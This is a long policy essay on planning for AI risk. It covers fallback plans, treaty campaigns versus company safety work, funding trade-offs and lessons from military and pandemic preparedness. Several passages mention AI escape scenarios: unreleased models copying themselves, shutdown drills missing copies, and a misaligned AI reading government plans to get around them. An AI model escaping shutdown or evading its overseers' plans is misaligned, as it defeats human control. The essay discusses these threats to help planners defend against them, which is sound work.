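| Fully published, like the alternatives in *AI 2040* | Prepare, criticise and suggest improvements | Opponents quote the reassuring parts |

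Announcing a fallback can help a lot by letting outsiders prepare. Suppose the main plan has a 43% chance of working, and the fallback would rescue 40% of the failures if hospitals and regulators knew about it but only 20% if they didn't. Keeping the fallback secret gives a 54% chance of success overall. Publishing it does better unless that cuts the main plan's chance below 24%, a much bigger drop than most of the experiments suggest.

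### Conditions for publishing

A fallback needs to be public if other people have to carry it out. A hospital can't practise working without AI if nobody has told it that a shutdown is possible. A fallback meant to deter a rival also needs to be public. But a company's list of the weaknesses in its own monitoring should go only to regulators and evaluators, because attackers could use it.

Announcing a fallback is more likely to weaken the main plan if the plan's opponents would like the fallback. Treaty supporters who say they will back a careful company if the talks fail are offering the treaty's opponents what they already want. But a company that says it will stop training and ask for a halt if its alignment research stalls offers nothing to people who want to go faster, and it gives its own staff more reason to make the research succeed.

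Even a strict fallback can cause complacency if people overestimate it. A politician might argue that there is no need to slow down because the government has a kill switch, even though Curi notes that experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems. The answer is to publish test results along with the fallback. If a shutdown drill took nine hours and missed a third of the copies, that should go on the first page.

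**Planners have more reason to be cautious about announcing a fallback when the main plan is close to success and depends on effort.** In the last month before a vote on a treaty, a detailed plan for losing could discourage campaigners and give wavering politicians an excuse to vote against it. Planners can avoid some of this by publishing early, when few people are paying attention to the vote, which also gives others time to prepare.

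## Strategies that help or hinder one another

Treaty campaigners and alignment researchers rarely work for the same organisation, and nobody decided how many people should do each job. Some people who worry about AI risk join AI companies, while others lobby governments, design inspections or organise protests. Together, their efforts resemble an investment portfolio without a manager. They can hedge against a strategy failing, even if each group believes in only one, as long as the groups don't do one another too much damage. Moral hazard is one of several ways they can do such damage.

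### How much damage is too much

Suppose two independent strategies each have a 30% chance of getting the world through safely, and only one of them has to work. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If each strategy cuts the other's chance by a share k, this becomes:

chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − 0.3 × (1 − k))²

| Effect of each strategy on the other's chance | Chance that at least one works |
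|---|---|
| Raises it by a fifth | 59% |
| None | 51% |
| Cuts it by a fifth | 42% |
| Cuts it by 46% | 30%, the same as running one alone |
| Cuts it by 60% | 23% |

Two groups can therefore seriously hinder each other and still both be worth having. The limit on how much they can do so is much lower when their chances of success are unequal. If one strategy has a 30% chance and the other only 5%, the weaker one is worth pursuing only if it cuts the stronger one's chance by less than about 12%, from 30% to roughly 26%. Someone who thinks a treaty is nearly hopeless will therefore object to a treaty campaign that makes a careful company's work even slightly harder.

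The calculation also assumes that one strategy can fail without ruining the other. Companies can still try their own approach after a treaty campaign fails, but if a company builds a misaligned superintelligence, there may be nobody left to sign a treaty. If the company always built superintelligence before a treaty was agreed, the overall chance of success would be the company's 30%, regardless of the treaty campaign's own chance of success.

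### Two camps or two plans

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (October 2025), Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, asked the field to choose between two camps. He describes Camp B as wanting nobody to race to superintelligence, and Camp A as wanting to race there safely, usually because its members think somebody will build it anyway and would prefer their own company or country to do it.

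People from both camps, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. The more demanding 2025 statement that Tegmark promoted called for a prohibition on superintelligence until people could build it safely and the public wanted it. He invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign, and none did. He thinks Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for new medicines.

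Several people who replied thought the distinction was useful but disliked being asked to take sides. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* instead distinguishes two plans. Plan 1 is to get countries to stop the race and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the transition go as well as possible even if nobody can stop the race. Like Greenblatt's lettered plans, they suit different levels of political will, so someone working on one can hope the other succeeds. The writer, who expects alignment to be very hard, worries that talk of sides will push careful Plan 2 researchers closer to colleagues who mainly want their own company to win.

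It is less clear how many people really support both. One commenter on Tegmark's post described a third group, who are deeply uncertain and want both strategies to get enough resources. Another called this group "fake" and guessed that almost nobody should be treated as a member, but admitted they could be wrong.

Nobody can settle an argument about other people's sincerity, but one easy test is whether people who work on Plan 2 will say publicly that a verified international halt would be better if governments agreed to one. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* expresses frustration that so many won't. Some have honest reasons, such as fearing that a long pause would become unstable or create a stifling bureaucracy. Anyone who believes a halt would be worse than the race isn't hedging between the two plans, and it would help to know who they are.

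### Inside and outside the companies

Safety researchers at AI companies can get their employers to do things that outsiders can't. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, they have persuaded companies to set aside significant computing power for alignment research. A company that sees itself as careful can also pay for political campaigns. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action to counter a political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

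Campaigners reply that these researchers make the companies look responsible while the race goes on. Felix de Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US told Transformer that climate activists learned decades ago not to let industry set the narrative. He thinks some people in AI safety still see certain companies as the good guys, even though all the leading developers are in the same race.

Working at a company may also keep people quiet. According to Tegmark, someone at a top AI company said he would have signed the 2025 statement if he hadn't feared for his career. An OpenAI employee replied that colleagues should feel free to sign, and said they knew of nobody who had suffered for supporting SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. A third person suspected that people feared how their employers might behave in the future.

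Campaigners can make life harder for insiders too. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, which opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, but the lockdown probably made employees less willing to side with campaigners in public. The two approaches can still help each other. For example, campaigners can point to the employees' letter in July, in which people building AI asked for tools to slow it down.

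### Racing, export controls and treaties

A country that races to stay ahead gives its rivals a reason to race too. Some people defend racing as a route to a treaty. As one commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* sets out this view, governments won't accept a pause until they have seen frightening demonstrations, so a careful developer should build the systems first, use them to rally world leaders, and then use its lead to work on safety.

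Nuclear history offers an example for each side. In June 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but it meant to keep its own bombs until the system was working, and it began testing them at Bikini Atoll 17 days later. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. In 1979 NATO decided to put new intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate about them. Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles began to arrive in 1983, but in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty abolishing all their ground-launched missiles of that range.

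NATO had said from the start that its missiles were negotiable. An AI developer that claims to be racing for the sake of a treaty could likewise say which agreement would make it stop. It would have much less time than NATO, though, because an AI project, unlike a missile, could reach superintelligence during four years of talks.

Export controls cause a similar argument. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Chinese side complained about the restrictions when the two governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Supporters say the controls preserve the lead that a careful company would use for safety work, and that inspectors would have fewer Chinese chips to find. Critics say the controls convince Beijing that Washington wants to contain it, and push China to build its own chip industry, whose output would be harder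 for outsiders to count.

Six months after Geneva, with the controls still in force, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. So the controls had not made every agreement impossible. But neither side had to give up much for this one, and both would have to give up far more to limit AI development.

### Keeping secrets and showing your work

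In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety. Secrecy makes it harder for a careless rival to copy the model, but also for outsiders to check the company's work.

*AI 2040* relies on developers publishing their methods, while Davidson's frozen-chips alternative needs tight security around algorithms. A government that switched from the first plan to the second after two years couldn't take back what its rivals had already learned from the published methods. Giving inspectors full access while keeping the details from the public would leave both plans open, although the inspectors might leak those details.

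The OpenAI employee who replied to Tegmark also thought that a prohibition on superintelligence would drive companies or nations to develop it in secret. One answer was that the 2025 statement doesn't mention enforcement, and that biologists in the 1970s agreed to hold off on recombinant DNA research without any laws requiring it. That comparison is optimistic, since the biologists weren't competing for the sums of money now at stake in AI.

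### Rivals for attention

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes how AI ethics researchers, who mostly study harms AI already causes, reacted angrily to the public letters of 2023 about superintelligence and extinction. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the extinction letter "openly regulatory interference". Critics feared that talk of future catastrophe would distract from present harms.

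In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the US and the UK, those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these results don't show what happens to funding and regulators' agendas. A parliamentary committee with time for only one of these issues has to choose, even if readers can worry about both.

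*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the general argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms weak, because ChatGPT's success more simply explains both the investment boom and the growing fear of catastrophe. But it accepts that such talk could distract people if it was abstract, concerned only future systems and played down present harms.

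Campaigns about everyday harms might even recruit people for the larger cause. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial that Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about different AI harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

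*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach and colleagues, also recommends campaigning on everyday concerns. The research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026. It reports in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) that one story worked with all of them. The story started with jobs, children and privacy, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and only then turned to future catastrophe.

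These tests measured how people responded to a message, not what they would demand a year later. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that safety campaigners who joined a broad anti-AI movement would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" with a poor understanding of the problem. He gave the dispute over data centres' water use as an example. Someone who joins a campaign over water use may well leave once the company agrees to use less.

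### Whether radicals hurt moderates

A group that breaks the law could make other campaigners look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look dangerous. Social scientists call either result a radical flank effect.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about one activist group and then about a moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics included damaging property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

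| Climate experiment: average score of the moderate group | After a group with peaceful tactics | After a group with radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the group | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| How radical its tactics seemed | 19.1 | 14.9 |

The animal rights experiment produced a similar gain in support, about a seventh of a standard deviation. In both experiments the radical group lost support. The radical group's aims, unlike its tactics, made no clear difference to support for the moderates. If that holds for AI, a campaign to ban superintelligence won't make a modest safety bill more popular by comparison, but it probably won't hurt the bill either.

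The gain is small. Even if a moderate campaign's chance of success rose in proportion to its support, a 30% chance would become only about 32%. Simpson and colleagues also warn that their design favoured a positive result because people read about the two groups in quick succession. In a real campaign, opponents would try to persuade the public that the two groups were the same.

Other experiments give a mixed picture:

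- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which extreme tactics reduced support for the cause itself. They covered animal rights, Black Lives Matter and protests against Donald Trump.
- Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment in which extreme climate protests cost the activists support but made people more concerned about climate change.
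- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, showed people invented newspaper articles about a campaign over university catering in the UK (485 people) and one against fracking in the US (455 people). In the UK the radicals raised support for the moderates. In the US the main effect was that the radicals lost support.

Studies of real protests find weaker effects. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* covers 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of the radical group Last Generation rose, support for the moderate Fridays for Future rose in the articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets, but fell in comments at right-leaning ones. These patterns disappeared over longer periods.

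*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examines a British group that blocked roads and disrupted sporting events for three years. It concludes that the group didn't turn the public against climate policy, although its effect on support for the climate movement was ambiguous. The press wrote mostly about the disruption, and 32% of *Daily Mail* articles that mentioned the group used the word "eco-zealots".

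Peaceful disruption therefore seems to do moderates little harm, and may help them slightly. Violence is riskier, particularly for a young cause whose groups most people can't tell apart. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the man linked to a violent attack had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over two years. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally, but it still had to explain the connection. One commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* noted that PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organisations but can't keep their reputations apart because their names are so similar.

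Nobody seems to have run a radical flank experiment on AI groups. Researchers could easily adapt Simpson and colleagues' design, with a hunger strike or a break-in as the radical tactic and a bill on outside audits as the moderate aim.

### Coordinating without anyone in charge

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that climate groups can use very different tactics because they agree on the overall goal. She suggests that AI groups meet regularly to look for a common aim. They could then divide the work without adopting each other's tactics. Company researchers are best placed to measure how quickly AI is automating research, treaty experts can turn those measurements into triggers, and campaigners can make politicians care about them.

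They could also keep their own strategies but agree not to attack one another's fallbacks. A treaty campaigner could still argue that a careful company is too dangerous a main plan, but wouldn't oppose the monitoring research that everyone will need if the talks fail. Company staff could still doubt that a treaty is possible, but wouldn't lobby against the inspection equipment a treaty would need.

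Some campaigners couldn't honestly agree to this because they think safety research helps companies justify racing. That is a disagreement about k, the damage one strategy does to another. Someone who thinks the research halves a treaty's chances should oppose it, while someone who thinks it cuts them by 5% should usually tolerate it. If both sides stated a figure, they could at least see how far apart they are.

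Tegmark offers an option to company employees who are afraid to speak out alone. They can email him to say they will sign the statement if a certain number of their colleagues do. This works like a treaty that takes effect only once enough countries have joined.

Money is harder to coordinate because each funder sees only its own grants. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues, without giving figures, that Plan 2 gets far more funding, so even people who have more hope in Plan 2 would do more good by giving extra money to Plan 1. Someone who shared *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the Effective Altruism Forum complained, also without figures, that most of the effective altruism movement's money and influence was in Camp A.

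The argument works even if Plan 1 is much less likely to succeed. Suppose Plan 2 has $90 million and a 30% chance of success, Plan 1 has $10 million and a 10% chance, and quadrupling either plan's budget would double its chance, as in the budget-split model. An extra $1 million raises the chance that at least one plan works by 0.34 percentage points if it goes to Plan 1, but only 0.15 if it goes to Plan 2. This is why one commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* thought a plan's neglectedness should matter more than how likely people think it is to be needed.

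But a little interference can reverse the answer. If the extra $1 million for Plan 1 also cuts Plan 2's chance from 30% to 29.7%, the gain falls to 0.07 points and Plan 2 becomes the better choice. Two strategies can do each other a lot of damage and both still be worth running, but a funder deciding where to put the next grant has to consider even small amounts of interference.

Work that both plans need is therefore especially good value. Verification technology is the clearest case, since a treaty needs it for inspections and a careful company needs it to find out whether its rivals are slowing down too. The field is short of specialists. Research on which campaigns work would also help both plans, and it is cheap. Social Change Lab raised about $240,000 in a year for its work on AI, climate and animal rights movements. Backers of rapid AI development launched a single political fund with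 $100 million, about 400 times as much.

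## What military contingency plans and pandemic playbooks show

People planning for superintelligence have had only a few years to learn how their strategies fail. Armed forces have planned for failure for more than a century, and the COVID-19 pandemic tested nearly every government's fallbacks in 2020.

### Branches, sequels and levels of detail

The Allied landing in Normandy in 1944 needed the right combination of moonlight and tide, which occurred on only three days in early June. General Eisenhower chose 5 June, then postponed the landing by a day when the forecast turned stormy. If the weather had also been too bad on 6 and 7 June, he would have had to wait about two weeks. Military planners call these prepared options *branches*. A *sequel* is a plan for what comes after the operation, and US planners prepare different sequels for victory, defeat and stalemate.

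The later date would have been a poor fallback because it depended on the weather too. On 19 June a severe storm hit the Channel and wrecked one of the Allies' artificial harbours.

AI plans contain some branches but few sequels. A government that orders a company to shut down a dangerous AI system needs sequels for at least three outcomes: the shutdown works, the shutdown fails, or officials can't tell whether copies are still running.

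US joint plans, which involve more than one military service, also list their assumptions. Marshall (2011), in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution*, quotes the official distinction between facts, which planners know to be true, and assumptions, which they only suppose are true. Assumptions must be realistic, and planners should include only those they need to continue planning. They are then supposed to keep checking each assumption and prepare a branch, or alternative plan, in case it proves false.

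Nobody can write every plan in full, so US planners work at four levels of detail:

| Level | Name | What planners write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commander's estimate | Possible courses of action and a recommendation |
| 2 | Base plan | The general approach and the main forces it needs |
| 3 | Concept plan | A shortened plan that staff would have to expand before using it |
| 4 | Operation plan | Full instructions, including which units move, when and how |

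The same idea would help AI planners decide where to focus. People might have to stop a runaway training run within minutes, so that fallback needs to be at level 4, with names, phone numbers and passwords. Switching from a failed treaty to domestic regulation would take months, so level 2 or 3 may be enough. *AI 2040*'s brief sketches of what to do if talks fail are roughly at level 1 or 2. That is a reasonable start, but somebody in government would have to expand them before the talks began.

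Plans also go out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Management and Review of Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan (JSCP)-Tasked Plans* (2011) sets a schedule for senior officers to review important plans, with other government departments taking part. After a review, leaders can refine a plan, adapt it, drop it or carry it out. Because the reviews are scheduled, nobody has to trigger one by saying that a colleague's plan is failing. Without such reviews, old planning assumptions can stay in use. According to Mengesha and colleagues, disaster scenarios that American officials wrote in the mid-2000s went on shaping the country's list of emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed.

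Exercises can reveal problems that a review misses, but people have to remember the results. In 1999 General Anthony Zinni, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, ran an exercise called Desert Crossing about what would happen in Iraq if Saddam Hussein fell. The participants expected serious instability. Before the 2003 invasion, Zinni, by then retired, suggested that his old headquarters look at the exercise again. By his account, the staff had never heard of it.

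### Thirty years of planning for war with Japan

From about 1906 until 1939, American planners prepared for a war with Japan under the codename Orange. In early versions of the plan, the army would hold Manila in the Philippines, then an American colony, while the main fleet crossed the Pacific to relieve it and defeat the Japanese navy.

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 undermined this plan. It allowed the United States and Japan battleships in a ratio of 5 to 3, but stopped the United States from adding fortifications in the Philippines or Guam. Naval officers of the time reckoned that a fleet lost about a tenth of its fighting strength for every 1,000 miles it sailed from its base. Manila is about 5,000 miles from Hawaii, so the strength of the American fleet on arrival would be:

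5 × 0.9^5 = 2.95

The fleet would have been no stronger than Japan's when it arrived, even if it had lost no ships on the way. It would also have had to pass the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana islands, which Japan had gained in the First World War.

| Assumption | Why planners doubted it | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet could sail straight to Manila | Distance, weak bases and Japanese-held islands along the route | By the mid-1930s, they planned to capture islands on the way and build bases there |
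| The army could hold Manila until help came | Capturing the islands could take two years or more | The army would defend only the entrance to Manila Bay |
| The United States would fight Japan alone | Germany's growing threat to Europe | New plans, codenamed Rainbow, covered wars with several enemies |

In November 1940 the head of the US Navy, Admiral Harold Stark, set out four strategies, labelled A to D. He recommended D, which meant defeating Germany first and staying on the defensive in the Pacific. That became the basis of American strategy.

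The planners were right about a lot. The navy's advance across the central Pacific in 1943 and 1944 resembled the later Orange plans, and the Marines had already spent years practising landings on defended islands. Students at the Naval War College had fought Japan in more than 100 war games. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later said that only the suicide attacks near the end of the war had surprised them, but the attack on Pearl Harbor had been a surprise too.

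The US fallback in the Philippines failed badly. Under the Orange plan, the army would retreat to the Bataan peninsula, beside Manila Bay, with enough supplies for about 43,000 soldiers to last six months. In 1941 General Douglas MacArthur replaced this with a plan to stop the Japanese on the beaches, and moved food and ammunition forward to support it. Japanese troops broke through in December, and he went back to the old plan, but it was too late to move enough of the food to Bataan. About 80,000 soldiers and 26,000 civilians ended up there with rations for about a month. MacArthur cut the rations in half in early January, and the starving troops surrendered in April.

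MacArthur could go back to the old plan in a day because it was only a document, but moving the supplies took much longer. An AI company that keeps an abandoned strategy as a fallback should check what it is dismantling in the meantime, such as a safety team or a set of older models that people can still supervise.

### Finding the assumption that could break a plan

The Orange planners had over 30 years to notice their mistakes. Planners can look for such mistakes deliberately with assumption-based planning, a RAND technique for finding the assumptions a plan depends on. Dewar writes in *Assumption-Based Planning* that the aim is to face an organisation's uncertainties honestly, rather than to estimate how likely its plan is to succeed. According to RAND's 2002 summary of the book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, surprises often come from assumptions that leaders had forgotten or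 didn't know they were making.

The Plan C roadmap, for a careful company without an international deal, is a good test case. If the company needs four months for safety work before it hands AI development over to AI systems, the plan assumes that it will be at least four months ahead of its competitors when the time comes.

Step 1 is to list the plan's assumptions and identify those it depends on. The assumed length of the company's lead is one of them, because with a one-month lead the company would have to either hand over control with three months of safety work undone or let a rival overtake it.

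**Step 2 is to ask what could plausibly break it.** A rival could steal the company's best model. A government could force the company to share it. Or the company may already be wrong about its lead because a rival is keeping a stronger model to itself. For example, OpenAI had still not released GPT-6.1 Astra in mid-November 2026, so anyone judging OpenAI only by its public models would have underestimated it.

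**Step 3 is to choose signposts**, which are early signs that an assumption is weakening. Suppose rivals matched the company's last three models after nine, seven and five months. If this trend continues, they will match the next one after three months, which is less than the plan needs. A signpost set at four months would be reached too late. One set at eight months would have been reached when the gap fell to seven, leaving two more generations of models in which to respond.

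Step 4 is to protect the assumption, for instance by guarding the model against theft. Step 5 is to prepare for the assumption to fail, perhaps by working out in advance which safety work would fit into a single month. The technique doesn't need a computer model or agreed probabilities, so a safety team could try it in an afternoon, long before anyone starts a full Robust Decision Making study.

It also has an obvious weakness, since people may not notice the assumption they most need to question. Britain's plan for pandemics assumed influenza even in its title, the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*.

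### Plans that met a pandemic

An international index published in 2019 ranked the US first and the UK second out of 195 countries for pandemic preparedness. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later concluded that the UK was "ill prepared", according to VaccineNation's *UK COVID-19 Inquiry demands fundamental change*.

**The UK prepared for the wrong disease.** The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* (July 2024) found that the government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and had never been properly tested. When COVID-19 arrived, the government neither followed nor adapted the strategy, and eventually abandoned it. The strategy largely treated the spread of a new virus as unstoppable, so it concentrated on coping with the consequences. NHS Providers (2024) reports that the Inquiry also found too little attention to testing, contact tracing and isolation. When ministers decided in March 2020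 that they had to stop the spread, they had to improvise a lockdown because they had no plan for one.

An AI plan could fail in the same way if it covered only one kind of emergency. A government ready for criminals misusing a public chatbot might have no useful response to an unreleased model copying itself.

**Leaders didn't know the plan.** In 2016, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the staff of the US National Security Council wrote a 69-page playbook for outbreaks, including those caused by coronaviruses. It listed questions for officials to ask at each stage and the decisions that followed. For example, officials were to check whether health workers had enough protective equipment and, if not, decide whether to release supplies from the national stockpile.

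The Trump administration received a briefing on the playbook in 2017 but never adopted it as policy. When *Politico* published it in March 2020, an official said it was dated and that newer policies had replaced it. The official may have been partly right, since the administration had published a biodefence strategy in 2018. In May 2020, Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, said the Obama administration had left no plan, then admitted he was wrong.

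The playbook might not have made a huge difference. It could remind officials to check the supply of masks, but not give them any.

The US government distributed about 85 million N95 masks, which filter out small particles, from its stockpile during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and never paid to replace them all. Early in 2020 the stockpile had about 12 million N95s and 30 million simpler surgical masks. Health officials estimated that a severe year-long pandemic would require 3.5 billion N95s, so the stockpile had only about 0.3% of what the country might need.

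Officials had a difficult choice. At a dollar each, 3.5 billion masks would have cost $3.5 billion. If masks last five years, replacing them as they expired would have cost $700 million a year, which was more than the stockpile's whole budget at the time, and much of that budget went to protecting people against anthrax.

The ability to make masks quickly would have been a cheaper reserve. The health department paid a company to design a machine that could make 1.5 million masks a day and received the design in 2018, but never paid anyone to build it. Making 3.5 billion masks in a year would take about seven of these machines, which would be easier to store than the masks. Governments could likewise keep a factory ready to produce AI inspection equipment in large numbers.

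**Officials found the problems in exercises but didn't fix them in time.** From January to August 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises with 12 states and many federal agencies. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, and 586,000 Americans died. Officials were confused about which department was in charge. They found that they lacked the money and clear legal powers to respond, and American factories could not make enough protective equipment. The department finished its report in January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19.

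No government could have rebuilt its supply chains in a few weeks, but Britain had less excuse because its warning came more than three years before the pandemic. The report on Exercise Cygnus, a three-day influenza simulation in 2016, described the country's preparations as "not currently sufficient" for a severe pandemic. According to Peters in *The MJ*, a local government magazine, the Inquiry heard that the lessons had been kept secret from councils, which would have had to carry out much of the response. By mid-2020 officials had completed only about a third of the recommendations, partly because staff had been busy preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal.

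In Alice, another British exercise that year, officials rehearsed their response to an outbreak of MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus. They asked for quarantine plans and for more information on how South Korea had handled the disease.

**Nobody was clearly in charge.** The UK Covid-19 Inquiry wants each of the UK's governments to have one committee of senior ministers and one group of senior officials responsible for major emergencies. According to its *About this module*, it also wants the UK government to stop putting a single department in charge of preparing for each emergency. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government, would take over, because a health department can't decide by itself what to do about schools and borders.

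This seems to contradict Mengesha and colleagues' advice to choose a lead agency for each type of AI crisis. The two approaches can be compatible if the lead agency handles the technical problem and the centre of government handles everything that follows. A technology department could order an AI model shut down, but it couldn't run the hospitals that depended on the model. Britain has not settled how to divide these roles for AI. Mengesha and colleagues report that the Cabinet Office led a national assessment of emergency capabilities in 2026, but that the government has named nobody to work out what responding to an AI crisis would require.

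The Inquiry's second major report, published in November 2025, covered decisions during the pandemic and summarised the governments' response as "too little, too late", according to NEN's *COVID verdict*. The Inquiry cited modelling suggesting that a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, nearly half the total. It accepted that a lockdown had become necessary, but blamed this on the governments' earlier failure to act. Ministers had no fallback, so they were left with only the most drastic option.

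### How South Korea used a smaller outbreak

In 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea and visited several clinics and hospitals before doctors identified the disease. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. The government at first refused to name the affected hospitals, and the public was furious.

Parliament changed the law within two months of the first case. Investigators gained powers to trace contacts through phone locations and card payments, and regulators later gained the power to approve new tests quickly in an emergency. The government also hired more investigators and raised the status of its disease control agency. In December 2019 the agency rehearsed an outbreak of an unknown pneumonia in a family returning from China.

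On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases of COVID-19, its officials met about 20 medical companies and asked them to develop tests. They approved the first test about a week later. By the end of the year, South Korea had recorded about 900 deaths. The UK, with a population about 30% larger, had recorded more than 70,000.

Preparation explains only part of the difference. Many South Koreans already wore masks when they were ill, and the country has no open land border. Many people elsewhere would object to investigators searching their phone records. South Korea was also lucky. It had prepared for its last outbreak, as Britain had for influenza, and the next virus happened to resemble the one South Korea had prepared for. But fast approval of tests would have helped against almost any new disease.

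Unlike the UK, South Korea acted on its warning while people were still angry. AI companies and governments have also had warnings, including the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. But Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill was still in committee more than four months later.

### How far the comparison holds

Infections in Britain were doubling every three or four days in March 2020, so a week's delay multiplied them by between three and five. AI capabilities double over months, which gives governments more time to see a general trend coming. However, an escaped AI system may act within minutes, and an intelligence explosion could compress years of progress into weeks. Scheduled reviews and exercises every three years are useful for gradual changes, but for an escape or an intelligence explosion, officials need to have agreed beforehand what to do and given somebody the authority to do it.

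A rival state or a misaligned AI system might read a government's plans and look for a way around them, which a virus can't do. Military planning is therefore a better guide than pandemic playbooks on this point, though armed forces also find it hard to take a clever opponent seriously. In Millennium Challenge, a US military exercise in 2002, the retired general playing the enemy used unexpected tactics to sink 16 American ships early on. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do.

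The Inquiry recommends bringing in red teams, people from outside government who challenge its plans. AI planners need red teams too, and should allow them to defeat a plan in an exercise. The Inquiry also recommends that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six, saying who will do what, unless national security prevents it. AI planners would have to use that exception more often, partly because AI systems trained on public text might learn about the weaknesses the exercises reveal. They could still publish how many problems an exercise found and how many remain after six months, without describing them.

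Influenza pandemics occurred in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so health planners knew roughly what to expect. South Korea had also dealt with MERS before COVID-19. Superintelligence has no such precedent, and AI incidents so far may resemble it even less than influenza resembled COVID-19. AI planners should therefore be even more wary of basing their plans too closely on the last incident. A plan with an owner, a budget and a tested way to act would be useful whatever the next incident looks like.

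Emergency plans would also be useful whoever is in office, but a new administration has to know about them. In January 2017 outgoing American officials rehearsed a pandemic with their successors. By early 2020, about two thirds of the incoming officials who took part had left. The next president will take office in January 2029, weeks after Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research. If he is roughly right, people who have been in their jobs for a few days might have to decide whether to use an emergency plan. Outgoing officials could rehearse the plan with their successors between the election and the inauguration, then train the successors' deputies the same way, since some of those deputies will probably be in charge a year later.
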